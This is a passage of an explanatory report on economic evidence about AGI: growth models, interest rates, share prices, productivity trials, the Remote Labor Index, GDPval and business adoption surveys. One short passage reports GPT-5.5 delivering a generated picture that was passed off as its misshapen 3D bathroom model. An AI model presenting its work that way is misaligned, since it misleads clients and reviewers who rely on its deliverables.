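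On these assumptions, American labour productivity would grow 1.5 percentage points a year faster for ten years, or about 16% in total. The forecast also includes a rise of 7%, or almost $7 trillion, in world output. But the ten years begin only once firms have widely adopted AI, so the forecast depends on an assumption about when that will happen.

McKinsey's *The Economic Potential of Generative AI*, published in June 2023, estimated that 63 business uses of the technology, such as answering customers and writing code, would be worth $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. The higher figure was roughly 4% of world output, which was then about $100 trillion. McKinsey also calculated that existing technology could in principle automate activities that take up 60% to 70% of employees' time. Yet it expected generative AI to add only 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth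 through 2040, depending on how fast firms adopted it and what the displaced workers did next.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu started from the same exposure ratings and reached a far smaller number in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which circulated in draft in 2024 before appearing in a journal. The paper uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which describes how savings on individual tasks add up across the economy. If a task accounts for 5% of all costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy saves 0.5%. This saving is a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain.

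| Step | Figure | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23% | 4.6% |
| Labour cost saved on each | 27% | 1.2% |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | 53.5% | 0.66% |

Acemoglu estimated a total factor productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, down from 0.71% in his first draft. Cowen, who quoted the draft in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), stressed that 0.71% was the total for the decade, or 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowered the 0.66% estimate to less than 0.55%, because his figures for cost savings came from trials of tasks that are easy to learn and check. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his forecast for the GDP gain as 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years, which is larger partly because firms would also invest more.

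Changing one input at a time shows how much the result depends on each.

| Change | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| Labour cost saving of 50% instead of 27% | 1.2% |
| Half of all tasks exposed instead of a fifth | 1.7% |
| All exposed tasks worth automating | 2.9% |
| All three changes together | 13% |

With all three changes, Acemoglu's method produces almost as large a gain as Goldman Sachs forecast, so the disagreement is mostly about the inputs, and the 23% matters most. It comes from a 2024 study of computer vision led by Maja Svanberg at MIT, which found that most vision tasks would cost more to automate than to leave to people. The figure is probably too low for language models, because thousands of firms can rent the same model by subscription, whereas a bakery that wants a camera to check its ingredients has to pay for its own system. A low figure could still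 turn out to be right if firms are slow to reorganise.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published figures into the same formula and found a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). Cowen had called a gain of that size plausible in his reply to the draft. In September 2025, Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* applied the framework to newer evidence and projected that AI would raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035. That is more than twice Acemoglu's TFP estimate, but still a fraction of a percentage point a year.

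*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the broader criticism that Acemoglu claimed to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but left out the most important ways it could have one. For example, he did not count new scientific discoveries because he thought large effects from them were unlikely within ten years. He also kept the exposed share at the level that raters had judged possible in 2023. His figure is a reasonable, if low, estimate of how much the AI of that year would raise productivity, but it is not evidence against AGI or large effects from it. If a system could do every task, the exposed share would be close to 100%, and the theorem, which works well for small changes, would no longer be reliable.

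### Models in which AGI brings explosive growth

Some economists have directly modeled what would happen if machines could replace people at every task. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the case that this would lead to explosive economic growth, by which they meant about 30% a year.

In today's economy, doubling the number of machines without doubling the number of workers less than doubles output, because each worker has more machines than she can use well. Nobody can manufacture workers, so this limits growth. An AI system that can do any job removes the limit, because firms can spend their income on more machine workers, which produce more income. Growth then follows a simple rule:

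growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

If a society invests 30% of its output, each dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, and 5% of the machines wear out each year, the economy grows by 10% a year without any new inventions. For it to grow by 30% a year at the same rates of investment and wear, each dollar of machines would have to produce $1.17. But if each dollar of machines produces only 50 cents and 20% of them wear out each year, as may be true of computer chips, investing 30% of output would not replace them.

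Adding research to the model makes growth explosive. AI systems doing research find ways for each dollar of machines to produce more, and the extra output pays for more of these systems, so the growth rate keeps rising. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible, but that confidence in it was not yet justified. A reply from the Foundation for American Innovation, *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), called such work useful as a thought experiment but limited in its methods.

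In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages would change as machines gradually learn to do more complex tasks. In their model, if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, people always have work and wages may rise forever. If human abilities have a ceiling and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation moves faster than society can build up capital, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks before there is enough equipment to keep them productive.

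These models show that AGI could transform the economy without any further breakthrough, which supports one part of the predictions made in 2023 and 2024. But they assume AGI exists to study its effects, so they provide no evidence about when it will arrive.

### Bottlenecks

Most economists who doubt explosive growth point to the tasks that AI would leave undone. Imagine a firm that has to design its products and then build them. Its output is the harmonic mean of how much it can do of each task:

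output = 2 / (1/design + 1/building)

Suppose a firm's work is half design and half building, and its output is 1 when productivity in each is 1. If AI makes design ten times as productive, output rises only to 1.82. Even if design becomes free and unlimited, output rises to 2 at most, because the firm can still build only as fast as before.

The example assumes that the designers leave. If they instead become builders as good as the existing ones, building capacity doubles and output reaches 4. How much a bottleneck limits output therefore depends partly on how easily people can move to the remaining work.

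The effect on output also depends on how much work remains. In the same model, if tasks that make up a share s of the economy become free and nobody changes jobs, output grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − s). Software is about 2% of American GDP, so making it free would raise output by about 2%. If tasks that make up 90% of the economy became free, output would be ten times as large.

Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI as a system that can do all remote work falls between these cases. In 2020 the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that jobs that people can do entirely from home account for 46% of American wages. If AI made the same share of the economy's work free, output would rise by about 85%. Over ten years, that is growth of more than 6% a year, well above the roughly 4% that experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect if AI progress is rapid. So bottlenecks can justify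 the economists' modest forecasts only if adoption is also slow or remote work is harder to automate fully than it looks.

Jones and Tonetti built the most detailed model of bottlenecks, which they call weak links. They estimated from American data that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If no more tasks had moved from people to machines after 1950, 87% of the growth in private businesses' total factor productivity through 2023 would not have happened.

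Jones and Tonetti then projected two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises slowly, reaching only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy develop as the computer industry has, growth explodes and income becomes infinite around 2060, which in practice means the model is no longer usable. Even then, growth doesn't explode until machines take over the last few human tasks. The historical data behind these projections is shaky, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks had been automated in each year. They call this a "heroic measurement" and warn that their numbers may change.

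*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example of a weak link in research. Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits while making its dangers arrive sooner, because a criminal can do great damage to the whole chain by breaking one link.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that the two camps differ largely because economists treat bottlenecks as serious constraints. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario that Jones considers, mainly because it predicts earlier automation. Even 13% growth would be extraordinary, since it would double the economy in under six years.

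### Competence and coordination

Firms also lose output when people have to work together, and Shane Legg helped to build a model of what would happen if AI agents could work together without that loss. Legg and two economists at Google DeepMind published an essay, *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), on 29 October, and published the mathematics two days later in *Organizing Intelligence*. They argue that AI has become so capable while the economy has changed so little because tests measure a single AI agent, whereas firms compete as organisations.

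They separate competence, which is skill at tasks such as coding, from coordination, which is the ability to work with others. Competence raises what each worker produces but does not change how large a firm should be. Coordination determines how large it can grow before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting goals cost more than an extra worker adds. In their worked example, the best number of workers is

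m = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is the average coordination of the firm's members. Ordinary workers have a c of 0.75, which gives a best size of 6. At 0.9 it would be between 16 and 17, and at 0.99 it would be 174. Once c passes 1, every extra worker makes the others more productive and the best size has no limit. Imas, Koh and Legg call AI beyond this point supercooperative. They call it supercompetent if it beats every person at the tasks themselves.

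Human teams can beat an AI that is better than the average person. A person's competence is also the harmonic mean of their skill scores, so a coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a competence of only 1.8, as does a writer with the opposite scores. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both skills and has a competence of 5.

The example has 14 people: six coders, six writers and two coordinators. When firms can rent AI that matches the average person in competence and coordination, all 14 people stay in their jobs because they could earn only 0.25 elsewhere. But the pay of the coders and writers falls from 4.15 to 2.90, and that of the coordinators from 2.41 to 1.30. Skilled people had earned a premium because they were scarce. Firms can copy an AI as many times as they like for the cost of computing, so output grows, its price falls and the premium shrinks. Imas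 concluded on Substack that AI would probably affect wages before it affected employment or the structure of markets.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people can get 0.25 outside these firms. In another version of the example, Imas and colleagues raise that figure to 1. As AI improves at its tasks, the number of coders and writers in a mixed firm of people and AI falls steadily to zero, while their pay stays at 1. If AI improves at coordination instead, all 12 lose their jobs at once when firms made up only of AI become cheaper. Where minimum wages, benefits or contracts keep pay from falling, job losses could therefore come before pay cuts. A country's employment figures could also stay stable until shortly before a sudden change.

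Imas and colleagues present these results as scenarios, not forecasts, and they chose the numbers for illustration. Their evidence that coordination holds AI back today is more concrete. They cite tests in which teams of AI agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks because the agents misunderstood one another, lost information when handing over work or failed to check it. In other tests, adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39% to 70% worse. They also cite Noam Brown of OpenAI, who attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to agents working together.

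If they are right, the time horizons that METR measures for single AI agents could keep doubling without much effect on the structure of the economy. Their model also gives a reason to expect any change to be abrupt. The best size of an all-AI firm would grow from 34 to 174 as coordination rose from 0.95 to 0.99, and a test of single agents would not detect the change.

### Interest rates

Anyone who expects to be much richer in twenty years has less reason to save today. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish built a test of AI forecasts on this idea in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, which they first set out in January 2023. If investors expected transformative AI, they would save less and borrow more, and real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would rise. Fear of human extinction would have the same effect, because there is no point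 in saving for a year that nobody will see. In the standard model,

r = ρ + θg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures impatience, g is the expected growth of people's consumption, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3% with growth of 2% and 31% with growth of 30%.

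Long-term real interest rates can be used to test whether investors expect transformative AI without having to define AGI, and anyone who thinks the market is wrong can bet against it. Using surveys from many countries, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that these rates rise when people expect faster growth. They concluded that rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI soon.

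The test is much better at detecting near-certainty than at detecting a serious possibility. Suppose that in ten years growth will either jump to 30% or stay at 2%. In the world of explosive growth, people would be so rich that a bond's payment would be worth almost nothing to them, so they value a 30-year bond almost entirely for the ordinary world. The formula then gives these increases in its yield:

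| Chance of explosive growth from year ten | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 percentage points |
| 25% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 5.3 |

Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 1.5% in January 2023 and about 2.5% in late 2025. If AI caused the whole increase, that would mean investors had come to see a roughly one-in-four chance of explosive growth. But large government deficits and the central bank's interest rates can also raise yields, and similar bonds paid close to 4% around 2000, when few investors expected AGI. The rates of late 2025 are strong evidence that the market did not regard transformative AI as almost certain, but they can't show whether investors put the chance at 5% or 20%.

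The argument also assumes that bondholders expect to share in the growth. If they expect AI's owners to get most of it and fear for their own jobs, they will save more, which lowers rates. Investors may also have failed to consider the question, and an investor who has considered it can't easily profit from their mistake. She would have to bet against long-term bonds and possibly bear losses for years before others changed their minds, and she could never collect if AI killed everyone. These objections make low rates weaker evidence against AGI, but they don't make them evidence for it.

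### Share prices

Sarma and colleagues count investment among the more useful signals about AGI because investors have their own money at stake. In *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, the Associated Press (2026) reported the largest such investment to date. Anthropic raised about $81 billion on 19 November 2026 by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The share price rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

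A share price depends on both how likely a company is to succeed and how much it would earn if it did. At 25 times yearly profits, a common ratio for a large and successful company, a valuation of $1.75 trillion corresponds to profits of $70 billion a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $100 billion in 2024 without AGI. The same valuation could reflect a 10% chance of earning $700 billion a year and a 90% chance of earning nothing. Investors could therefore agree on the price whether they expect Anthropic to become another successful software company or see a small chance that it will run much of the economy.

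Anthropic sold only about 5% of the company, so enthusiasts could set the share price without convincing most investors. According to Fortune, the shares fell below $83 within a week and then stood about 45% above that price on 4 December. The best estimate of when AGI will arrive is unlikely to have changed that much in about two weeks.

The fall in other AI shares that autumn is equally hard to read as a forecast. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November and ended about 12% below its October record. The main index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the 5 November sell-off to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory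 in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. These concerns are about profits, while METR reported on 20 November that AI's abilities were growing faster than before.

AGI could hurt the share prices of the companies that build it. If several companies had it, competition could push the price of machine work towards the cost of computing, and customers would get most of the benefit. Governments might also tax the profits heavily or take control of the technology. High real interest rates would reduce what future profits are worth today. Investors could therefore expect AGI soon and still be unwilling to value Anthropic at $1.75 trillion.

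## Evidence from trials and tests on real work

Acemoglu assumed that AI saves 27% of the labour cost of each task it takes on. He averaged the results of two early studies, in which AI cut the time people spent on writing by 40% and raised the output of customer support staff by 14%. Such studies compare workers who are given an AI tool with workers who are not. Since 2025, researchers have also tested whether AI can complete whole jobs by itself.

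### The trials of 2023

Three studies from 2023 supported much of what businesses expected from AI. They are now out of date because the models they tested are several generations old.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer support agents at a company that sells business software. The company gave them an assistant based on a version of GPT-3, which suggested replies during text chats with customers. Agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestions. Some got the assistant months before others, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues an hour. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, while the most skilled gained little, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). This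 is probably because the assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations, so its suggestions added little to what they already knew.

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang ran an online experiment with 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers. Each did two 20- to 30-minute writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, Noy and Zhang gave a random half of them access to ChatGPT. On the second task, this group took 40% less time than the others. Experienced people from the same occupations, who did not know which writers had used AI, rated the group's work 18% higher.

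Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran two experiments with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, giving GPT-4 to some of them. In one, consultants worked through 18 tasks involved in inventing a new shoe and bringing it to market. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher. In the other, consultants used a spreadsheet and notes from interviews to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in. The researchers designed this problem so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, by including details in the interviews that changed the meaning of the figures. Of the consultants without AI, 84% reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received some training in how to use it.

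A current model might well solve the brand problem. But the consultants had no way of knowing that it was harder for GPT-4 than the shoe tasks, and many accepted a wrong answer they would probably have avoided working alone. A firm that measured only speed would not have noticed these errors.

The gains in customer support also depend on what a firm measures. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a more recent field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where AI improved agents' interactions with customers but did not help them solve more customer problems. It also disrupted the work of the best agents.

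### Why a faster task may not replace anyone

Suppose ten copywriters produce 100 product descriptions a week, and AI cuts the time for each by 40%, as in Noy and Zhang's experiment. The firm could keep six writers and still produce 100, or keep all ten and produce 167. The choice depends mainly on whether anyone wants another 67 descriptions. If writing fills only half of each writer's week, the firm would need eight writers to produce 100, instead of six. If an editor has to approve every description and can manage only 110 a week, the firm can sell only 10% more, however fast the writers become.

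A trial can't show any of this, because it changes how a few people do a task while the rest of the firm and its customers stay the same. One trial came closer to measuring whether AI could replace workers. In 2024 Dell'Acqua and another team asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. But the exercise lasted a day and ended with a proposal, before anyone had to make or sell the product, so it doesn't show that the company could manage with half the staff.

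People also spend the time they save on less valuable work. METR (2026) analyzed programmers' conversations with coding agents and explained why finishing tasks ten times faster with AI probably doesn't create ten times as much value. Some of those tasks are extras, such as convenient little tools, that nobody would have built by hand. People also use AI only where they expect it to help, so the saving doesn't apply to the rest of their day.

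Anthropic's programmers added eight times as much code a day to the company's projects in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output, which is still far less than an eightfold increase. If researchers spent half their time on code and every experiment needed a fixed amount of it, removing that time would only double the number of experiments, which would need only twice as much code. The amount of code rose by far more than that, so if little of it was wasted, it must have replaced some other work. Kwa assumed that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as an earlier one, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

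Managers also have trouble measuring the gain. The technology chief of a sports company told The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, that it was hard to keep the finance chief's support for AI tools because the productivity benefits were difficult to prove.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Programming is the work that researchers have tested most, and their results vary widely.

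| Trial | Programmers | Work | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, published 2023 | 95 | A simple web server | 56% less |
| Google, 2024 | 96 | A complex task at the company | 21% less |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 | Their own projects | 19% more |
| METR, late 2025 | 10 from the earlier trial | Their own projects | 18% less |
| METR, late 2025 | 47 new | Their own projects | 4% less |

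The largest gain came from the most artificial task. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers built a web server from scratch as fast as they could. They had no existing code to understand, and nobody would have to maintain the result. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Google engineers did a task much closer to their usual work, but Paradis, Grey and colleagues warned that their estimated gain of 21% was very uncertain.

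*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, tested AI on real tasks that programmers chose from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The study randomly allowed AI on some of the 246 tasks and banned it on the rest. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

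Because only 16 programmers took part, the estimate of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers also knew their projects unusually well, which left less for AI to add. The error in their estimates matters more for predictions about AGI, because company leaders and surveys rely heavily on people's impressions of how much AI helps them. If experienced programmers can misjudge AI's effect by almost 40 percentage points on tasks they have just finished, an executive's estimate for a whole company deserves little weight.

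Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code, and more than 800 tasks. Both groups of programmers were faster with AI on average, but the confidence intervals included no effect. METR (2026) called the data unreliable and thought the real speed-up was probably larger. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who did, 30% to 50% held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 by hand, a saving of 90%. Others ran several agents at once, so they could not say how long any one task had taken.

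*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to help a lot. The programmer who gained most was only about 25% faster. These figures suggest that people could partly tell where AI would help but still overestimated how much. The reanalysis can't correct for the tasks that programmers never submitted.

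Because trials had become so difficult, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They said AI made them three times as fast, at the median, but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. METR (2026) had several reasons to think even the lower figures might be too high:

- Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3 times in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown in other programmers.
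- METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.
- Seven people claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more measures. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. Nobody had to pay, so this is weak evidence of what the tools are worth, but together with the refusals in the second trial it shows how attached programmers have become to them. By late 2025 AI was probably making most programmers faster. The speedup from the agents of late 2026 is unknown, and a conventional trial may no longer be able to measure it, because the programmers who gain most will not work without the agents.

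### The Remote Labor Index

Most of these trials measured how much AI helps a person who stays in charge, but the Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can replace that person. Researchers at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI give an AI agent the instructions and files for a real freelance project, then ask whether a client would accept its work.

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They started with 550 projects and removed those with missing files, private information or formats that judges could not open. The remaining projects and a few dozen from other sources made up the final 240. One project was to make five short animations advertising a pair of earbuds, another was to design a bathroom and draw up furniture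 plans for a flat, and a third was to make a browser game. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, while a few very large ones raised the averages to 29 hours and $633.

Three people compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. A project counts as complete if at least two think that the AI satisfied the instructions as well as the freelancer did, or better, and that a reasonable client would accept the result. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish.

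Judges agreed with one another 94% of the time, but high agreement is expected when almost all the work is bad. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of it at random would agree 95% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence that the judging was sound. They reviewed every piece of work that the judges had passed, then checked 50 random cases for good work wrongly rejected and found none.

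The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, teamwork and anything that requires talking to the client, which rules out tutoring, customer service and project management. They also left out most legal work, for privacy reasons, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. These omissions probably make AI look better than it would across all freelance work. However, the researchers also excluded content writing, partly because AI could already do much of it, and this makes AI look worse. A score of 40% therefore does not mean that AI can do 40% of freelance work, let alone 40% of all remote jobs.

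In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Most were cheap, and together they were worth $1,720 out of a total of almost $144,000. Many failures were crude. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, and about 18% of all deliverables had corrupt or unusable files.

The best score rose to 15.8% in July 2026, when the researchers tested Claude Fable 5. Part of this rise came from giving agents more resources. In 2025 agents could spend at most $30 on a project, and many had a limit of one hour. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents in the new tests had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the result. Fable 5 could spend $150. A business would want to give an agent these advantages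 too, so the higher score is a fair measure of what AI could do in July, but the 2025 score probably understated what was possible then.

Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the projects in November 2026, 13 months after AI had failed almost all of them. Anthropic's product page for the model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

Astra's score also shows how uneven AI's abilities are. It completed a fifth of the projects, which had a median length of 11.5 hours, although its time horizon of about 40 hours in METR's tests would suggest well over half. METR's tasks are mostly software, while the index is full of video, architecture and 3D design, where an agent has to look at its work and notice what is wrong. When the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they had taken people, it found that models did no worse on the long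 ones. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's forecast about all remote work, because a rising time horizon in software is little evidence of when AI will be able to edit a film or draw a usable floor plan.

### GDPval and FrontierCode

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also published in October 2025, reported much more favourable results. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. Other experts then compared a model's answer with a professional's, without knowing which was which. They judged the best model's answers, from Claude Opus 4.1, to be at least as good as the professionals' in 48% of cases. Two months later OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2.

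In the same month, AI matched professionals about half the time on GDPval and 2.5% of the time on the Remote Labor Index. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or presentation, and language models are best at text. The professionals also wrote down everything the model needed to know, whereas an employee often has to find out what the task is. GDPval is closer to ordinary office work than the Remote Labor Index is, so its high scores matter to banks and law firms. But they show that AI can produce a good document when somebody has specified it well, and firms still need employees to specify and check the documents.

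FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a change to a program on whether the people who maintain that program would accept it. This is harder than passing hidden tests, because code can work and still be too confusing to keep. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and Astra 42.8%. A year earlier, the best models had already solved about 80% of SWE-bench Verified, which relies on hidden tests.

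### What a firm would save

A firm cannot work out its savings from either kind of study, because a trial does not show whether the firm needs fewer people, and a whole-job test leaves out the cost of finding and fixing failures.

If a client gives every project to an agent first and hires a freelancer at the usual price whenever the agent fails, the client saves money only when running the agent and checking its work cost less than the freelancer's price multiplied by the agent's success rate. The average project on the Remote Labor Index costs $633, so this limit was about $100 at Fable 5's success rate and is $261 at Fable 5.2's. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150, so in July the client could easily have lost money. If Fable 5.2 costs no more to run, the client can now spend at least $111 on checking before losing money. On a $200 project, though, the limit for running and checking combined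 is only $83 at the same success rate.

Checking the work may be the larger problem. The index's judges took 11 minutes on average, but they could compare the work with a professional's finished version, and a client who had that would not need the agent. GPT-5.5 made a crude, misshapen 3D model of a bathroom, then delivered an attractive picture that was supposed to show the model but came from an image generator. A client who looked only at the picture would have paid for it. The researchers could not rely on AI to do the checking either. They adjusted an automated judge until its verdicts on older models' work matched people's, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people passed 6.3%.

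Some mistakes appear only after the client has accepted the work, such as when a builder follows the floor plan or a customer sues over an advertisement. None of these tests estimates what such mistakes could cost, and a firm that can't hold a freelancer responsible may have to bear the whole cost itself.

The index also uses a fixed set of projects, but clients change what they ask for as AI improves. In November 2026, *Work at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study with Upwork, found that clients were combining tasks in new ways and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. An agent could therefore complete every project that freelancers sold in 2025 and still leave them with plenty of work.

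## Evidence from adoption, output and jobs

Whether AI dominates business depends on what millions of firms do with it, which trials and tests can't show. There is no agreed threshold for dominance, but AI would have to be used in most working hours and make many routine decisions without human approval. Customers would spend a noticeable share of national income on it, and productivity growth, employment or both would move well outside their usual range.

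The table gives figures for the United States, where the data are best.

| Measure | 2024 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 5.4% (February, narrow question) | 25.0% (late 2026, broad question) |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 4.1% | 5.3% (August 2026) |
| Working time that generative AI saves | 1.6% | 2.1% (August 2026) |
| AI revenue compared with GDP | About 0.01% (OpenAI only) | About 0.2% (all AI, late 2025) |
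| Job losses across the whole economy | None found | None found (June 2026) |
| Code changes at Google DeepMind with no human help | Not published | About 12% (October 2026) |

### How many firms use AI

PwC's *2024 AI Business Predictions* reported that 73% of American companies had adopted AI in at least some areas by 2023, and that 54% had adopted generative AI. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers 1.2 million businesses, put AI adoption at 3.7% in September 2023 and 5.4% in February 2024.

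Much of the gap comes from which firms are in the sample and how much each one counts. PwC doesn't describe the companies behind its figure, but consultancies mostly question executives at large firms. The Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a national bank as one business each. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, that 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Only 0.9% have 250 or more, but those firms employ 56% of workers. If 80% of these large firms and 10% of the others used AI, 11% of all firms would be using it, but they would employ 49% of workers.

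Weighting has a smaller effect in the real data. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of senior executives, weighted in the same way, found 78% at about the same time. Weighting the Census figures therefore closes only 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%, so other differences must matter a great deal. Allen thought that differences in the samples and in what each survey counted were probably the main reason for such gaps. Executives may also know more about their firm's use of AI than whoever fills in the Census form, and they may want to look up to date.

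Measured adoption also depends on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. A bakery that used ChatGPT only to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that among European firms that use AI, 35% use it for marketing and sales and only about 21% for production. When the Census Bureau changed the question to "any of its business functions", the share of American businesses reporting AI use rose from about 10% to 17% almost at once.

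Other surveys show how much the result depends on the sample. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* puts adoption at 46.6%, based on what businesses spend through Ramp's payment system. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses and found that 86% used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). These graduates are probably keener on new tools than the average small-business owner, but even among them, only 15% had fully integrated AI into their main operations.

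The Census series is still the best guide to the trend, provided that figures from before and after the change of question are not compared. In November 2025 it seemed to show adoption stalling. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported that the employment-weighted rate had slipped to 11% and that use had fallen sharply at the largest firms. Adoption has since risen, as measured by the new question. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the rate between 17% and 20% from December to May, and it had reached 25.0% by the time of Goldman Sachs' December report, described in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, the rate rose from about 30% in February to 41% in October, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

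Willison also found that the question changed again on 19 October. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" because an executive order required federal agencies to use that name for AI. The form explains that SI was formerly called AI, so the change may not affect the answers much.

Businesses used to overestimate how quickly they would adopt AI. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using it to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's report on a government comparison of forecasts and outcomes. By late 2026, actual use was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier.

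### How much of the work involves AI

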